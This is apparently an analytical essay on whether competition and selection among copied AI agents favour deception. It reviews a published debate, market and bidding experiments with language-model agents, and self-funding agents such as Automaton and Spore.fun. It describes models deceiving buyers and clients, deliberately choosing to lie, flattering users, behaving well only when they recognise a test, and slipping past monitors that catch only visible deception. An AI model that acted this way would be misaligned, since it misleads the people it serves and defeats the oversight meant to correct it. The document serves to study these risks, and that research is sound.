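Another objection is that AI systems may understand how their developers select them and hide the traits that developers would reject. Boudry and Friederich reply that such a system would already have to be selfish, so the objection assumes what it sets out to prove. Their reply works against the claim that selection creates scheming systems from nothing, but not against functional deception, which requires no prior motive. Developers may keep a model that happens to look more honest in tests than it is in use over one that is more honest but looks less so.

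*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) models this possibility. Each belief in a population of models has a score on an alignment test and an actual effect. Repeated testing can spread deceptive beliefs to the whole population, although better evaluators and adaptive tests reduce the problem. Because the beliefs are abstract, the simulation shows how breeding with a faulty test can go wrong, but not how often this happens with real models.

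*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) sides with Boudry and Friederich, arguing that people select AI systems for usefulness and therefore get submissive ones. According to the paper, the danger is sycophancy, because an AI that slavishly pleases its users can reinforce their unrealistic beliefs or unhealthy emotions and make them more extreme.

That is reassuring about domination but not about deception. An assistant that confirms a false belief because users prefer agreement meets the functional definition of deception, since it misleads the user and the behaviour persists because it is rewarded. Breeding for docility can therefore produce agents that deceive the breeder, even without rivals or scarcity.

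### Breeders, ecosystems and the exchange in PNAS

In *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels distinguish two scenarios. In a breeder scenario, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, AI systems spread or disappear in an open environment where nobody sets the criteria. Boudry and Friederich call these domestication and going feral.

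Researchers have run small ecosystems in closed computer environments. In Tierra, for example, programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Such environments have produced parasites, arms races and deception.

Müller and colleagues argue that some AI research is moving closer to this scenario. One example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which picks a coding agent from an archive, uses a language model to write a new version, and tests that version on programming benchmarks. Boudry replies that this is still breeding because people chose the benchmarks.

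Boudry is right about the criteria, but choosing a benchmark doesn't mean choosing every trait that goes with a high score. Animal and plant breeders have the same problem. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of domesticated species that return to the wild, notes that domestication changes organisms through unintended effects as well as deliberate selection. If the coding agents with the highest scores also tend to overstate what they have tested, selecting for scores will spread that habit as a correlated trait, even in a strict breeder scenario.

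Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators need measurable thresholds before they can use the distinction between the two scenarios. They propose assessing both a model's abilities and the capacity of the whole system around it to evolve. For deception, two useful measures would be how many copying decisions people make and how much of the deception those people would discover.

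Müller and colleagues also object to the comparison with animals. Breeders select livestock and crops for traits such as fur colour or the taste of milk, which don't affect how easy they are to control. Developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, and human control depends on people having more of it than the systems they control. Boudry answers that ability doesn't bring a desire to escape. Chess programs now far surpass the best human players and are no harder to control than they used to be.

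The payoff condition doesn't require a motive, so greater ability could favor deception even if it doesn't supply one. A more capable agent may be more persuasive, which raises r, and harder to catch, which lowers p. Greater ability in a chess program changes neither r nor p, because the program only chooses moves. In the earlier example, deception breaks even for an indifferent sender when r is 0.5 and p is 0.4. If r rises to 0.8 and p falls to 0.2, the same sender gains 2.2. But overseers can also use more capable AI, which might raise p.

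Another objection is that no single breeder controls AI. Anyone can modify a model with public weights, and users, platforms and criminals select for different things. Boudry replies that dogs and crops also had thousands of breeders with different preferences. This variety should make it less likely that all AI systems converge on one selfish type.

Variety may prevent convergence, but it also lets deceptive agents survive at some companies. Suppose that 90 of 100 equally large companies drop sales agents that mislead customers, while the other ten keep them. If the lies make those ten companies grow 5 per cent faster than the rest each quarter, their share of the market rises from a tenth to half in about 45 quarters, or 11 years. That gives customers and courts plenty of time to respond if they notice the change.

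Boudry condensed these answers into a letter to PNAS, *Domesticated, not feral* (2026). In July, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry replied in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that people can judge a complex AI system only by its outward behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to rule out. They add that a trade-off between usefulness and controllability makes this risk worse. Boudry answers that breeders likewise chose dogs by their outward traits for millennia, without knowing anything about genetics.

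Simple statistics support Müller and colleagues on this point. If a model passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at 95 per cent confidence. At a million uses a day, that is up to about 300 daily failures. Plant breeders had accidents too, such as potato varieties that turned poisonous. But thousands of copies of a model can share a fault from the day of its release, and a model, unlike a plant, may behave differently if it recognizes a test.

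The reply by Müller and colleagues also argues that deception gives AI systems leverage over people, which could help the systems acquire the ability to copy themselves with heritable variation. That ability would make the ecosystem scenario possible. In this argument, deception comes before uncontrolled selection, which reverses the usual order of the evolutionary story. Boudry counters that current models show only the appearance of deception, because they have no stake in its success. However, a system gains the same leverage over a person who acts on its false message whether or not it has such a stake.

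Both sides agree that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous and support restrictions on AI systems that copy themselves. Müller and colleagues warn that imperfect control favours whatever escapes it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. A correction that catches only visible deception may likewise favour less visible deception. Boudry accepts that people would probably find it very hard to eradicate feral AI systems, but expects a continuing contest like the one between computer viruses and security software, with neither side winning permanently.

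They disagree more sharply about how much evidence governments need before they act. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry objects that restrictions can also do harm. For example, several countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over fears of blood clots, although it prevented more clots than it caused. But Boudry accepts that catastrophic and irreversible risks may deserve special treatment. This disagreement is about policy under uncertainty and does not affect whether competition makes agents deceptive.

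### When the owner gains from the deception

Boudry and Friederich expect people to weed out AI systems that show signs of deceitfulness. This is reasonable when an agent deceives its developer or the client who uses it, because they bear the loss. But when the agent misleads outsiders, its owner may gain and so may have less reason to remove it.

If the owner keeps the 2 units that a lie earns on average in the example, the owner has no financial reason to punish the lie, so the penalty has to come from customers, courts, regulators or the platform on which the agent trades. If a regulator catches one such lie in a hundred, the fine must exceed 200 units, which is 20 times the value of the whole resource, for honesty to be more profitable.

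Control over copying offers no protection here, because an owner can use it to spread the profitable version. Boudry accepts that people may breed AI systems for harmful traits, and compares the result to cigarettes that tobacco companies designed to be as addictive as possible. Boudry attributes such harm to human intentions, such as making a profit, and not to blind evolution.

That distinction matters for predicting whether AI systems will develop a drive to preserve themselves. It matters much less for deception, where the more important question is who is harmed. If an agent's false claim leads a customer to overpay, the customer loses the same amount whether or not a marketing department chose the agent deliberately.

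An owner may have little desire to correct an agent's deception. Liu and colleagues trained a bargaining agent that bluffed about its budget. A client who used it to buy things would get a lower price and might regard the bluff as good service.

Outsiders have some protection when the developer and the client are different companies. A developer that sells the same model to buyers and sellers may lose business if the model lies for whichever side is using it. Some models also stay honest when lying would serve the client's objective, as GPT-5.5 did in the customer-service test KnownLieBench. But a client who profits from lies can choose a more compliant model, or retrain one whose weights are public.

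### How well developers' corrections hold

Boudry argues that deception currently lowers a model's fitness, because AI companies respond to it by retraining the model. If so, the companies are breeding against deception. But retraining protects people only if the change carries over to situations that the retraining did not cover.

Boudry cites a post by Will Rinehart as evidence that breeding against deception works. Rinehart argues that the competition to release new models has also given companies strong incentives to build better tools for alignment, which means making models behave as people intend. Rinehart points out that models have scored better on alignment tests over time.

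Test scores would rise if retraining had made models more honest everywhere, but also if models had become better at recognizing tests and behaved well only there. Developers who see only outward behaviour in tests cannot easily tell which has happened.

The scores could be very misleading, as an example with invented numbers shows. An older model might deceive in 40 of 100 test runs and recognize the test in ten, while a newer one deceives in 15 of 100 and recognizes the test in 70. If neither model ever deceives when it recognizes a test, the older one deceives in 40 of the other 90 runs (44 per cent) and the newer one in 15 of the other 30 (50 per cent). The overall rate of deception would fall by more than half, although the newer model was slightly more likely to deceive when it did not recognize a test.

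## Market experiments in which agents are copied, revised or dropped

Much of the dispute over breeders and ecosystems rests on analogies with animals. Since late 2024, researchers have also run small markets and games in which success decides which language-model agents continue. The agents' weights usually stay fixed, and later agents inherit text from earlier ones, most often a system prompt (the standing instructions a model reads before each task).

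### Two arithmetic markets with opposite results

Pilgrim and colleagues gave 20 agents the same arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. A typical problem was to find the difference between two products of five-digit numbers. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. Each began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer brought a fine of 500 and tokens were free. In the other, there was no fine for errors, but each output token cost one unit.

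When an agent's balance fell below zero, the program removed it. The program then picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation" for a new agent. In a third, neutral condition without money, the program removed two agents at random each round and copied others at random. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each condition ten times, using the same problems in all three.

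| Condition | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for errors | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

By the final rounds, prompts contained phrases such as "Double-check your calculations" in the first market and "You are a silent calculator" in the second.

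At first, agents in both markets lost money at about the same rate. With an accuracy of 37 per cent, an agent facing fines could expect to lose 0.63 × 500 − 100 = 215 units a round, and an agent paying for 309 tokens lost 209. The population facing fines later passed 80 per cent accuracy, the point at which an agent breaks even. Agents paying for tokens break even at 100 tokens, and their population was still using more than that in the last round.

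The agents did not know the payment rule or that they could go bankrupt. They received no feedback and remembered nothing between rounds. The model that rewrote the prompts did not know the rules either. No agent could therefore have adapted by working out what the market paid for, which leaves selection and any bias in the rewriting as explanations.

The neutral condition helps to separate the effects of rewriting from those of the market. Accuracy and token use both rose in that condition, which suggests that rewriting alone may favour longer and more careful prompts, although neither rise was statistically significant. Compared with the neutral condition, final accuracy was significantly higher in the first market, while accuracy and token use were both significantly lower in the second. Only the rise in token use in the first market could plausibly be due to rewriting alone.

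Family trees support the same conclusion. In eight of the ten runs with a charge for tokens, all the final agents descended from a single founder. This happened in none of the neutral runs, although the program replaced about two agents per round in both conditions.

This is strong evidence that selection can change what a population of agents does within 25 rounds, but the study did not measure deception. The agents had no private information and could not communicate, and what one earned did not reduce what another could earn. A wrong answer might mislead a real customer, but no agent earned more because someone believed a wrong answer. Short answers were profitable, and the errors were a side effect. Under the functional definition, these errors are closer to an honest mistake, like a capuchin's about a peccary, than to deception, like its false alarms over bananas.

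### Traits that change together

Accuracy collapsed in the second market even though nobody put a price on accuracy. A model that writes out its working uses more tokens and gets more answers right. Token use and accuracy correlated at 0.82 across all 1,751 agents and at 0.78 in the neutral condition, so the correlation comes from how the model solves problems, not from selection.

Biologists have a standard way to calculate such side effects. Lande and Arnold (1983), in *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters*, distinguish selection, which changes a population within a generation, from the evolutionary response, which depends on what the next generation inherits. The equation that connects them is

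Δz̄ = Gβ

In *Measuring and comparing evolvability and constraint in multivariate characters*, Hansen and Houle credit this equation to a 1979 paper by Lande and the method for estimating β in natural populations to Lande and Arnold.

Here Δz̄ is the list of changes in the average of each trait over one generation. The selection gradient β lists how strongly fitness depends on each trait when the others stay the same. G is a matrix containing the inherited variance of each trait and the covariances between them. With two traits, the equation becomes

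Δz₁ = G₁₁β₁ + G₁₂β₂

Δz₂ = G₁₂β₁ + G₂₂β₂

If fitness does not depend on the second trait at all, β₂ is zero, but the trait still changes by G₁₂β₁.

Let the first trait be token use and the second accuracy, both in standard deviations, so that G₁₁ and G₂₂ are 1. The observed correlation of 0.82 can stand in for G₁₂ because the agents differ only in the prompts they pass on. If the charge for tokens gives β₁ = −0.5, token use falls by 0.5 standard deviations in one generation and accuracy falls by 0.41. This simple form of the equation leaves out any bias in how the prompts are rewritten, which probably favoured accuracy in this experiment.

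Holsinger (2017), in *Selection on multiple characters*, compares inland and coastal garter snakes in California. The inland snakes had on average 16.21 more vertebrae in the body and 9.69 more in the tail. The inherited variance was 37.30 for tail vertebrae, and the inherited covariance between tail and body was 11.35. The estimated selection gradients were 0.414 for the body and 0.134 for the tail. Selection on the tail therefore accounts for 37.30 × 0.134 = 5.0 of the extra tail vertebrae, and selection on the body accounts for another 11.35 × 0.414 = 4.7. Nearly half of the difference in tails is thus a side effect of selection on the body, provided that selection caused the differences and that the inherited variances and covariances stayed constant.

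When traits are correlated, one can even change in the opposite direction from the one that selection on it favours. Holsinger also describes 94 bugs collected on the shore of Lake Michigan after a storm. A larger thorax improved a bug's chance of survival when its other measurements were equal, but the survivors had slightly smaller thoraxes than the bugs that died. This was because bugs with large thoraxes also tended to have large wings, which greatly reduced survival.

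### When false claims could spread as a side effect

False claims could spread the way errors spread among the arithmetic agents if copies inherit the habit of making them and the habit is linked to something the market pays for. El and Zou's sales models suggest one possible link, between vivid writing and invented details. Another could arise where agents earn more for being brief, if they stop checking their work but still report that they have checked it.

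Suppose that persuasiveness and the rate of false claims each have a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.4, and that the selection gradient on persuasiveness is 0.5. If false claims have no effect on sales, their rate rises by 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 standard deviations per generation. Weak enforcement can slow this rise without reversing it. If customers punish false claims mildly, so that the selection gradient on the rate is −0.1, the rate still rises by 0.1 per generation. It falls only when that gradient is below −0.2.

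An increase in false claims therefore does not prove that the claims themselves win sales. A false claim that spreads only because it accompanies persuasive writing misleads customers, but it is not deception in the functional sense. A developer could break the link between persuasive writing and false claims by giving the agent a verified list of facts to write from. This would be less effective against a lie that itself wins sales, because selection would also favour prompts that lead the agent to ignore the list.

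To distinguish the two cases, researchers have to measure the right traits. Stinchcombe, Simonsen and Blows (2014) point out that the equation covers only measured traits. If researchers count false claims but don't measure persuasiveness, the profits from persuasive writing will appear to come from lying.

Truthfulness could also decay if nothing profitable depends on it. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, created small models that reproduce by writing out a text "genome", which contains the program for training the next model and serves as its training data. One lineage carried 100 facts that had no effect on which offspring continued. After 300 steps, copying errors had altered 26 of them, and the model could answer 84 of the 100 questions. Another lineage carried instructions for a simple catching game, which Hintze did select for. Its score rose from 0.475, about the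 level of random play, to a perfect 1.0 in 107 steps.

The selected skill improved while facts not under selection drifted. An honest habit that no customer pays for might erode in the same way, but drift would mostly produce random errors rather than lies that help the agent.

### Bidders that rewrote their own instructions

Ying and colleagues measured deception in *Evolving Deception*. They wrote 50 scenarios in which two agents bid for a contract, each with a private profile stating its true skills, costs and deadlines. In one, a client needs an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. Neither bidder can honestly promise both, because one can build it for $3,500 but needs 21 days, and the other needs only ten days but charges at least $6,500.

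GPT-4o played the client and chose among the bidders based on what they said. A separate GPT-4o auditor compared the bidders' statements with the private profiles but did not influence the outcome. Two human experts who checked 50 sessions agreed with the client's choice 96 per cent of the time and usually agreed with the auditor about which turns were deceptive.

After a session, one of the two bidders learned whether it had won, received the client's feedback, and rewrote its own instructions. The main experiment tested six models on all 50 scenarios, both with explicit permission to deceive and without any mention of deception. These are the results without permission, where a deceptive session is one with at least one false statement:

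| Model | Win rate, before → after revision | Deceptive sessions | Deceptive turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max-Preview | 0.08 → 0.44 | 0.88 → 0.94 | 0.52 → 0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.04 → 0.20 | 0.84 → 0.92 | 0.40 → 0.60 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.02 → 0.32 | 0.88 → 0.92 | 0.44 → 0.56 |
| GPT-5 | 0.06 → 0.48 | 0.94 → 0.98 | 0.64 → 0.78 |
| Grok-4 | 0.10 → 0.40 | 0.86 → 0.90 | 0.36 → 0.48 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.04 → 0.36 | 0.90 → 0.96 | 0.54 → 0.70 |

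Every model won more often and deceived more after revising its instructions. The paper concludes that the agents learned to win by lying better, but its figures give reason for doubt. Before revision and without permission to deceive, the bidders lied in an average of 48 per cent of turns and won 6 per cent of the time. Permission alone raised the average share of deceptive turns to 67 per cent, but the win rate only to 7 per cent. After revision without permission, the bidders lied in 63 per cent of turns and won 37 per cent of the time. More lying therefore does not explain the gain by itself. The bidders may have learned which lies work, or they may have learned from the feedback how to write a better bid.

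The initial win rates are also oddly low for a contest between two bidders. In the sessions with single proposals, the two bidders' win rates add up to at most 0.16, which suggests that the client usually rejected both. The revising bidder may have learned, in part, how to make an offer the client would accept.

Ying and colleagues then compared three kinds of guidance for the revision. They asked the agent to reflect on how to do better (neutral guidance), told it not to lie (honesty guidance) or encouraged it to mislead (deception guidance). This comparison used only three models and ten scenarios, and the agents had permission to deceive throughout. Kimi won 90 per cent of its contests with deception guidance, but Gemini won all of its contests with honesty guidance.

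However, the honesty-guided agents still lied. They did so in only about 40 per cent of their turns, but Gemini and Kimi made 5.3 to 5.4 false claims per session under this guidance, compared with about 3.7 under neutral guidance. The paper interprets the higher count as the extra rhetorical effort that honest bidders need, although it defines the measure as the number of distinct deceptive claims. Because no competitor was truthful, the experiment cannot show that honest agents lose.

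Ying and colleagues also took instructions developed in one scenario and tested them in nine others. Gemini and Qwen won in all nine with deception guidance, while Qwen won 67 per cent, equivalent to six, with honesty guidance. They conclude that deception transfers between tasks better than honesty does, but the evidence is weak because there were so few scenarios and no honest agents.

There is better evidence that much of the lying was deliberate. Under neutral guidance, Gemini chose deception in its private reflections in 80 per cent of turns, and Qwen did so in 60 per cent. When asked afterwards, the agents recognised all the deception the auditor found. Some excused it as bluffing or as what their instructions required.

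### Whether deception is evolutionarily stable

The paper calls deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", a term that the biologist John Maynard Smith and the population geneticist George Price introduced in the early 1970s. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone uses it, any rare alternative does worse and dies out. Write u(D, H) for the payoff to a deceiver in a population of honest agents, and so on. Deception is then stable against honesty if

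u(D, D) > u(H, D)

or if these two payoffs are equal and u(D, H) > u(H, H). The definition concerns what happens when a population already consists of deceivers. A strategy can spread quickly when it is rare and still fail this test.

With the original numbers, the payoff condition gives an indifferent sender a gain of 4r − 0.5 from misleading a receiver. Suppose receivers grow more suspicious as deception becomes more common, so that r = 0.5 × (1 − x), where x is the share of deceivers. The gain is then 1.5 − 2x, so deception spreads while it is rare, breaks even at a share of 75 per cent, and loses 0.5 when everyone deceives. A few honest agents could therefore invade a population of deceivers, and the result is a mixture of the two. But if receivers never learn, r stays at 0.5, the gain is 1.5 whatever the share, and deception is stable.

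The client in the bidding contests could not learn, because it never saw the finished work, kept no record of broken promises and could not punish them. Even if deception were stable there, it might not be in a market where customers remember what they received.

The experiment did not test stability. Only one bidder in each pair revised its instructions, and it did so after one session. No population competed over generations, and no rare honest agent entered a group of deceivers. There was also no selection, because the revised instructions replaced the old ones whether or not they did better, which makes the process more like an individual rethinking its approach than like evolution.

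The experiment shows that models already prone to lying in such contests lie somewhat more after reflecting on a loss, even when nobody suggests lying. It does not show how deception first appears, because at least 80% of sessions in every setting were deceptive before any revision. That also left the share little room to rise.

### Cooperation across generations

An earlier experiment did have generations. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had 12 agents play a donation game. Each agent started with 10 units, and in every round a donor could give some to a partner, who received twice that amount. Everyone gains if everyone gives, but each donor does better in the short run by giving nothing. Donors saw how much their partner had given in the previous round, along with a short chain of earlier donations, so agents could earn a good reputation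 by giving.

After 12 rounds, the six richest agents survived. Six new agents then read the survivors' strategies and scores and wrote their own strategies. Vallinder and Hughes repeated this for ten generations, with five runs for each of three models.

On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became richer over the generations because they gave more, while GPT-4o agents gave less and less. Gemini 1.5 Flash agents showed no reliable trend. For Claude, the outcome also depended on how much the first generation gave. First-generation donations averaged 50 to 54 per cent of a donor's units in the three runs where cooperation took hold, and 44 and 47 per cent in the two runs where it failed.

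Selection is only one possible explanation for the changes in cooperation. New Claude agents often proposed more generous strategies than the survivors they had learned from, and new GPT-4o agents proposed less generous ones, so cooperation could have risen or fallen because of how each model rewrites advice. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they cannot rule this out, and they had no control in which survivors were chosen at random, like the one Pilgrim and colleagues later used. The agents also knew that the best-performing half would survive, so they could plan for it. They could not deceive one another about their records, because the program supplied the true ones.

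Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* that group size also matters. Three newer models each wrote hundreds of strategies, some when prompted to be selfish and others when prompted to serve the group. In a simulation, 512 users each picked a model and one of the two attitudes, then tended to copy users who earned more. Each run lasted 2,000 generations, and each setting had 100 runs.

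One game involved a resource that overuse depletes. When users played in groups of four, 56 per cent ended up with the cooperative attitude, and total earnings reached 91 per cent of the possible range. In groups of 64, only 19 per cent were cooperative, and earnings fell to 15 per cent of the range. In a large group, a selfish agent nearly always has someone to exploit. Small groups probably help because chance sometimes brings together four cooperative agents, who earn far more than other groups and attract imitators. The robots whose colonies reproduced according to a joint score benefited in a similar way.

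Imitating successful users can thus make a population more selfish when resources are limited. But the agents could not communicate, so selfishness here meant taking too much, and they had no way to mislead each other.

### Agents that pay for the right to act

In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) used wealth to determine which agents produced descendants. The agents worked together on tasks such as mathematics problems and financial research. Each had a fixed bid and a prompt describing when to act and what to do. At every step, the highest bidder among the agents ready to act took a turn and paid its bid to the agent that had acted before it. The last agent to act received the reward for the result. An agent could therefore profit by leaving the task in a state that a later agent would pay to continue.

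Agents also paid rent, and the program removed any whose wealth fell below zero. It created new agents by altering the prompts of the richest agents or correcting the prompts of failed ones. A population built on the small model Llama 3.1 8B started at 15.9 per cent on a mathematics test and reached 57.0 per cent in the best run. The average across runs was 43.9 per cent, below the 51.9 per cent that the same model scored working alone.

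The financial task shows more clearly that turnover matters. The full system averaged 52.5 per cent. The average fell to 33.5 per cent without copies of rich agents and to 26.0 per cent without corrected versions of failed ones, but only to 48.0 per cent without the auction.

Qi and colleagues did not measure deception, but their payment rule could reward it. Suppose a planning agent falsely reports that a problem is nearly solved, which leads another agent to pay it 3 units for the next turn. The planner keeps the 3 units even if the answer is wrong. If the second agent has 10 units and earns nothing, it goes bankrupt the fourth time this happens. The planner then loses that income unless other agents are equally gullible. Bankruptcy would therefore select against gullible agents as well as unhelpful ones, so r could fall even if no individual agent learned.

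A theoretical appendix covers agents that work against the rest. An agent that bids more than its actions are worth will eventually go bankrupt. But a group of colluding agents can survive if it earns at least as much from outsiders as it pays them, because payments within the group cancel out. An agent's wealth is therefore not a reliable sign of its honesty.

### Inheritance, scarcity and private information in one experiment

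In practice, selection can change the behaviour of a population of language-model agents within a few dozen rounds, even if no agent knows the rules. It can also weaken a useful trait that nobody pays for. The direction of the change depends on the payment rule, the size of the groups and perhaps the model. But none of these experiments shows selection making a population more deceptive, because none combines all the conditions that would allow it.

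| Experiment | Success decides what is copied | Agents compete for something limited | Private information to misreport | Deception measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilgrim and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No |
| *Evolving Deception* | No, one bidder revises its prompt | Yes, a contract | Yes | Yes |
| Vallinder and Hughes | Yes | Only for survival | No | No |
| Willis and colleagues | Yes | Yes, in one game | No | No |
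| Qi and colleagues | Yes | Yes, turns to act | Not tested | No |

Two other studies leave a similar gap. Masumori and Ikegami's agents, placed on a grid, could reproduce, but they all started with identical prompts, so selection had no initial differences in instructions to act on. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) simulates a used-car market in which some sellers advertise poor cars as good ones, but the researchers decided in advance which sellers would be dishonest and never replaced those sellers.

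Its results still suggest what selection might do. When nine of the 12 sellers were dishonest and buyers could see ratings, the dishonest sellers together took 10 to 17 per cent of the revenue. On average, an honest seller therefore took in at least 14 times as much revenue as a dishonest one. If the sellers with the most revenue were copied, dishonesty would probably decline. It might not if copying depended on profit and poor cars were so much cheaper to supply that dishonest sellers made more.

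Reputation may help less when buyers cannot judge what they received. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) simulates experts who, like mechanics, know better than their customers what service is needed. Experts with default or self-interested instructions tried to defraud customers when they could, and reputation had small and inconsistent effects on their honesty. Selection could therefore favour honesty among car dealers, whose customers can judge a car after buying it, while favouring dishonesty among mechanics.

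The missing experiment could combine Four Bridges with the arithmetic markets. The version of Four Bridges proposed earlier, in which only the loss from sharing food changes, would provide private information and controlled scarcity. Twenty agents could take turns as the informed player. As in the arithmetic markets, the program could remove agents that run out of points and copy the prompts of successful ones. The model that rewrites the prompts would not be given the rules. A control group in which prompts are copied at random would show how much rewriting alone changes the rate of deception.

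The same prompts would also govern how agents respond to one another's messages, so suspicion could evolve along with deception, as the robots' response to blue light did. If the scarcity argument is right, deception should increase more when sharing hurts the agent that shares than when it doesn't, and more than when agents are copied at random. If deception increases equally whether or not sharing hurts the agent, it is probably a side effect of some other trait.

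The researchers would first have to check that deception gives an agent an advantage in this game. Casey and colleagues report that at least one uninformed agent entered the death room in 94 per cent of runs, and that this rate was similar for most kinds of honest and deceptive behaviour. If rivals enter the room without being deceived, a deceiver gains little and selection would barely favour deception. Variation is less of a problem, because the models differed widely in how often they deceived, and a starting population could include several of them.

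A test of evolutionary stability would then put one honest agent among 19 deceivers, and one deceiver among 19 honest agents. If neither strategy has an advantage, the single agent's descendants will eventually take over by luck in about one run in 20, and three or more takeovers in ten long runs would happen only about 1 per cent of the time. If honest agents repeatedly took over a population of deceivers, deception would not be evolutionarily stable in that market, even if it had done well when most agents were honest.

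## Deployed agents whose continued running depends on income

In the market experiments, researchers paid for the computing and could stop the agents at any time. A few developers have released agents that must earn the money for their own computing and that stop running when they can't pay. These agents need income somewhat as an animal needs food, but whether that need pushes them towards deception depends on the market around them.

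### Seven features that would restore the pressure

The scarcity argument rests on four assumptions that fit animals in a forest. In a market of AI agents, they would hold if seven things were true together:

1. Agents differ in how honest they are. If all of them behave alike, income can change how many there are but not what they are like.
2. Someone or something copies successful agents. The copies may inherit prompts, memories or weights, and a person, a company or the agent itself may do the copying.
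3. Income decides which agents keep running. An agent with a patient sponsor survives whether or not its lies pay.
4. Agents compete for something rivalrous, such as a contract or a customer's budget. This makes s·V positive.
5. Customers and rivals can't easily check claims. They then believe more lies, which raises r, and catch fewer, which lowers p.
6. New identities are cheap. An agent that loses its good name can start again under another one, which limits the penalty c.
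7. No owner corrects bad conduct. An attentive owner could rewrite or withdraw a deceptive agent before it spreads.

Selection occurs among agents that differ from one another, are copied, and need income to keep running, but these three features don't by themselves make it favour deception. Pilgrim and colleagues' arithmetic agents had all three, and became more or less accurate depending on what the market paid for. The remaining features determine whether deceptive agents earn more than honest ones and whether anyone stops the deceptive ones.

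A misleading tactic can spread faster among copied agents if the copies inherit what their parents learned. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) compares this kind of inheritance, called Lamarckian evolution, with ordinary selection. Ordinary selection can be extremely slow while a useful variant is rare, and inherited learning overcomes this. Suppose that 1 per cent of sales agents use a misleading pitch that lets them spread 5 per cent faster per round than the rest. Selection alone takes about 92 rounds to bring the pitch to half of the agents. If 1 per cent of the remaining agents also discover the pitch in each round and pass it on, it takes about 31 rounds.

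Even reliable detection may not deter lying if a sender can easily replace its identity. With the earlier numbers, an indifferent sender gains 2 from a lie and loses 5 if penalized, so certain discovery would deter it. If it can escape the penalty by taking a new identity at a loss of 1, it still has a net gain of 1, even when every lie is discovered.

### Automaton, which stops when it cannot pay

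Conway Research's *Automaton*, an open-source agent template announced in February 2026, is an explicit attempt to make an agent's survival depend on income. The person who starts an automaton gives it an initial prompt, and it works in a continuous loop, paying for its own computing. As its balance falls, it switches to a cheaper model and drops nonessential tasks, and it stops running if the balance reaches zero.

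An automaton that does well can start a child, give it money and write its initial prompt. It can also edit most of its own code, and it keeps and revises a file describing its identity. A parent can therefore pass on what it has learned. Conway Research expects "selection pressure" to decide which lineages survive.

The template also contains rules against deception, fraud and manipulation, which rank above the agent's survival. The agent can't edit them, and every child receives them. If all automatons obeyed these rules, none would lie, however profitable lying was. The rules restrict concealment less. Under them, the agent must guard its reasoning, strategy and prompt against manipulation, and it owes nothing to strangers. An automaton that knew of a profitable opportunity could probably keep quiet about it without breaking any rule.

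Protecting the text of a rule does not ensure that a model follows it. The bidders in *Evolving Deception* often lied even when told not to. Automatons survive by covering their costs, and nothing in the template makes their income depend on how well they follow the rules. If some of them interpreted the ban loosely and earned more by doing so, their lineages would grow faster unless somebody noticed. The switch to a cheaper model could make this worse, because a weaker model may follow the rules less reliably, and the switch happens when the agent most needs money.

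An automaton has an owner, its creator, who has the right to audit every change it makes, but the template doesn't require the creator to do so. Christopher (2026), in *Autonomy vs. Guardrails*, reports an objection from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, that agents of this kind lengthen the feedback loop between people and AI. A creator who reads the logs every three months, rather than every day, could let the agent profit from a lie for three months before stopping it, and by then the agent may have created child agents.

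All of this describes a design, and Conway Research gives no figures for how many automatons have covered their costs, how many have had children, or whether the children behave differently from their parents. In the week of the launch, Christopher wrote in the crypto trade press that it was still unverified whether the accompanying computing service worked at any meaningful scale.

### Spore.fun, where a token's price decides who reproduces

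Spore.fun is older and has produced several generations. According to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025), Marvin Tong of the blockchain company Phala Network developed it as a "hunger games for AI agents". Each agent issues its own cryptocurrency token. An agent can produce two children once its token's fully diluted valuation (its price times the maximum number of tokens) reaches a threshold, which was $500,000 at the time, and agents that do badly drop out.

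Hu and Rong (2025) report in *Spore in the Wild* that the Spore.fun cycle worked as designed, with agents issuing tokens, using the proceeds to pay for computing, building an audience on social media and reproducing. *Conversable Complexity* (2026) stresses that the pressure on these agents comes from markets, online attention and encounters with people and other agents, with no benchmark set in advance. This makes Spore.fun closer to an ecosystem scenario than any of the laboratory markets are.

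People still influence what the child agents are like, because holders of the parent's token vote on proposals that determine each child's characteristics and purpose. Their role is similar to a breeder's, but they are unlikely to be strict about honesty, since they profit when the price of their token rises.

An agent can also reach the threshold for reproducing through a short burst of excitement among buyers, without doing useful work. If a billion tokens exist and the latest one sold for a twentieth of a cent, the valuation is $500,000, even if only a few hundred dollars have changed hands. Claims about what a token will be worth are hard to check, and money spent on one token can't be spent on another, so exaggeration could well be profitable.

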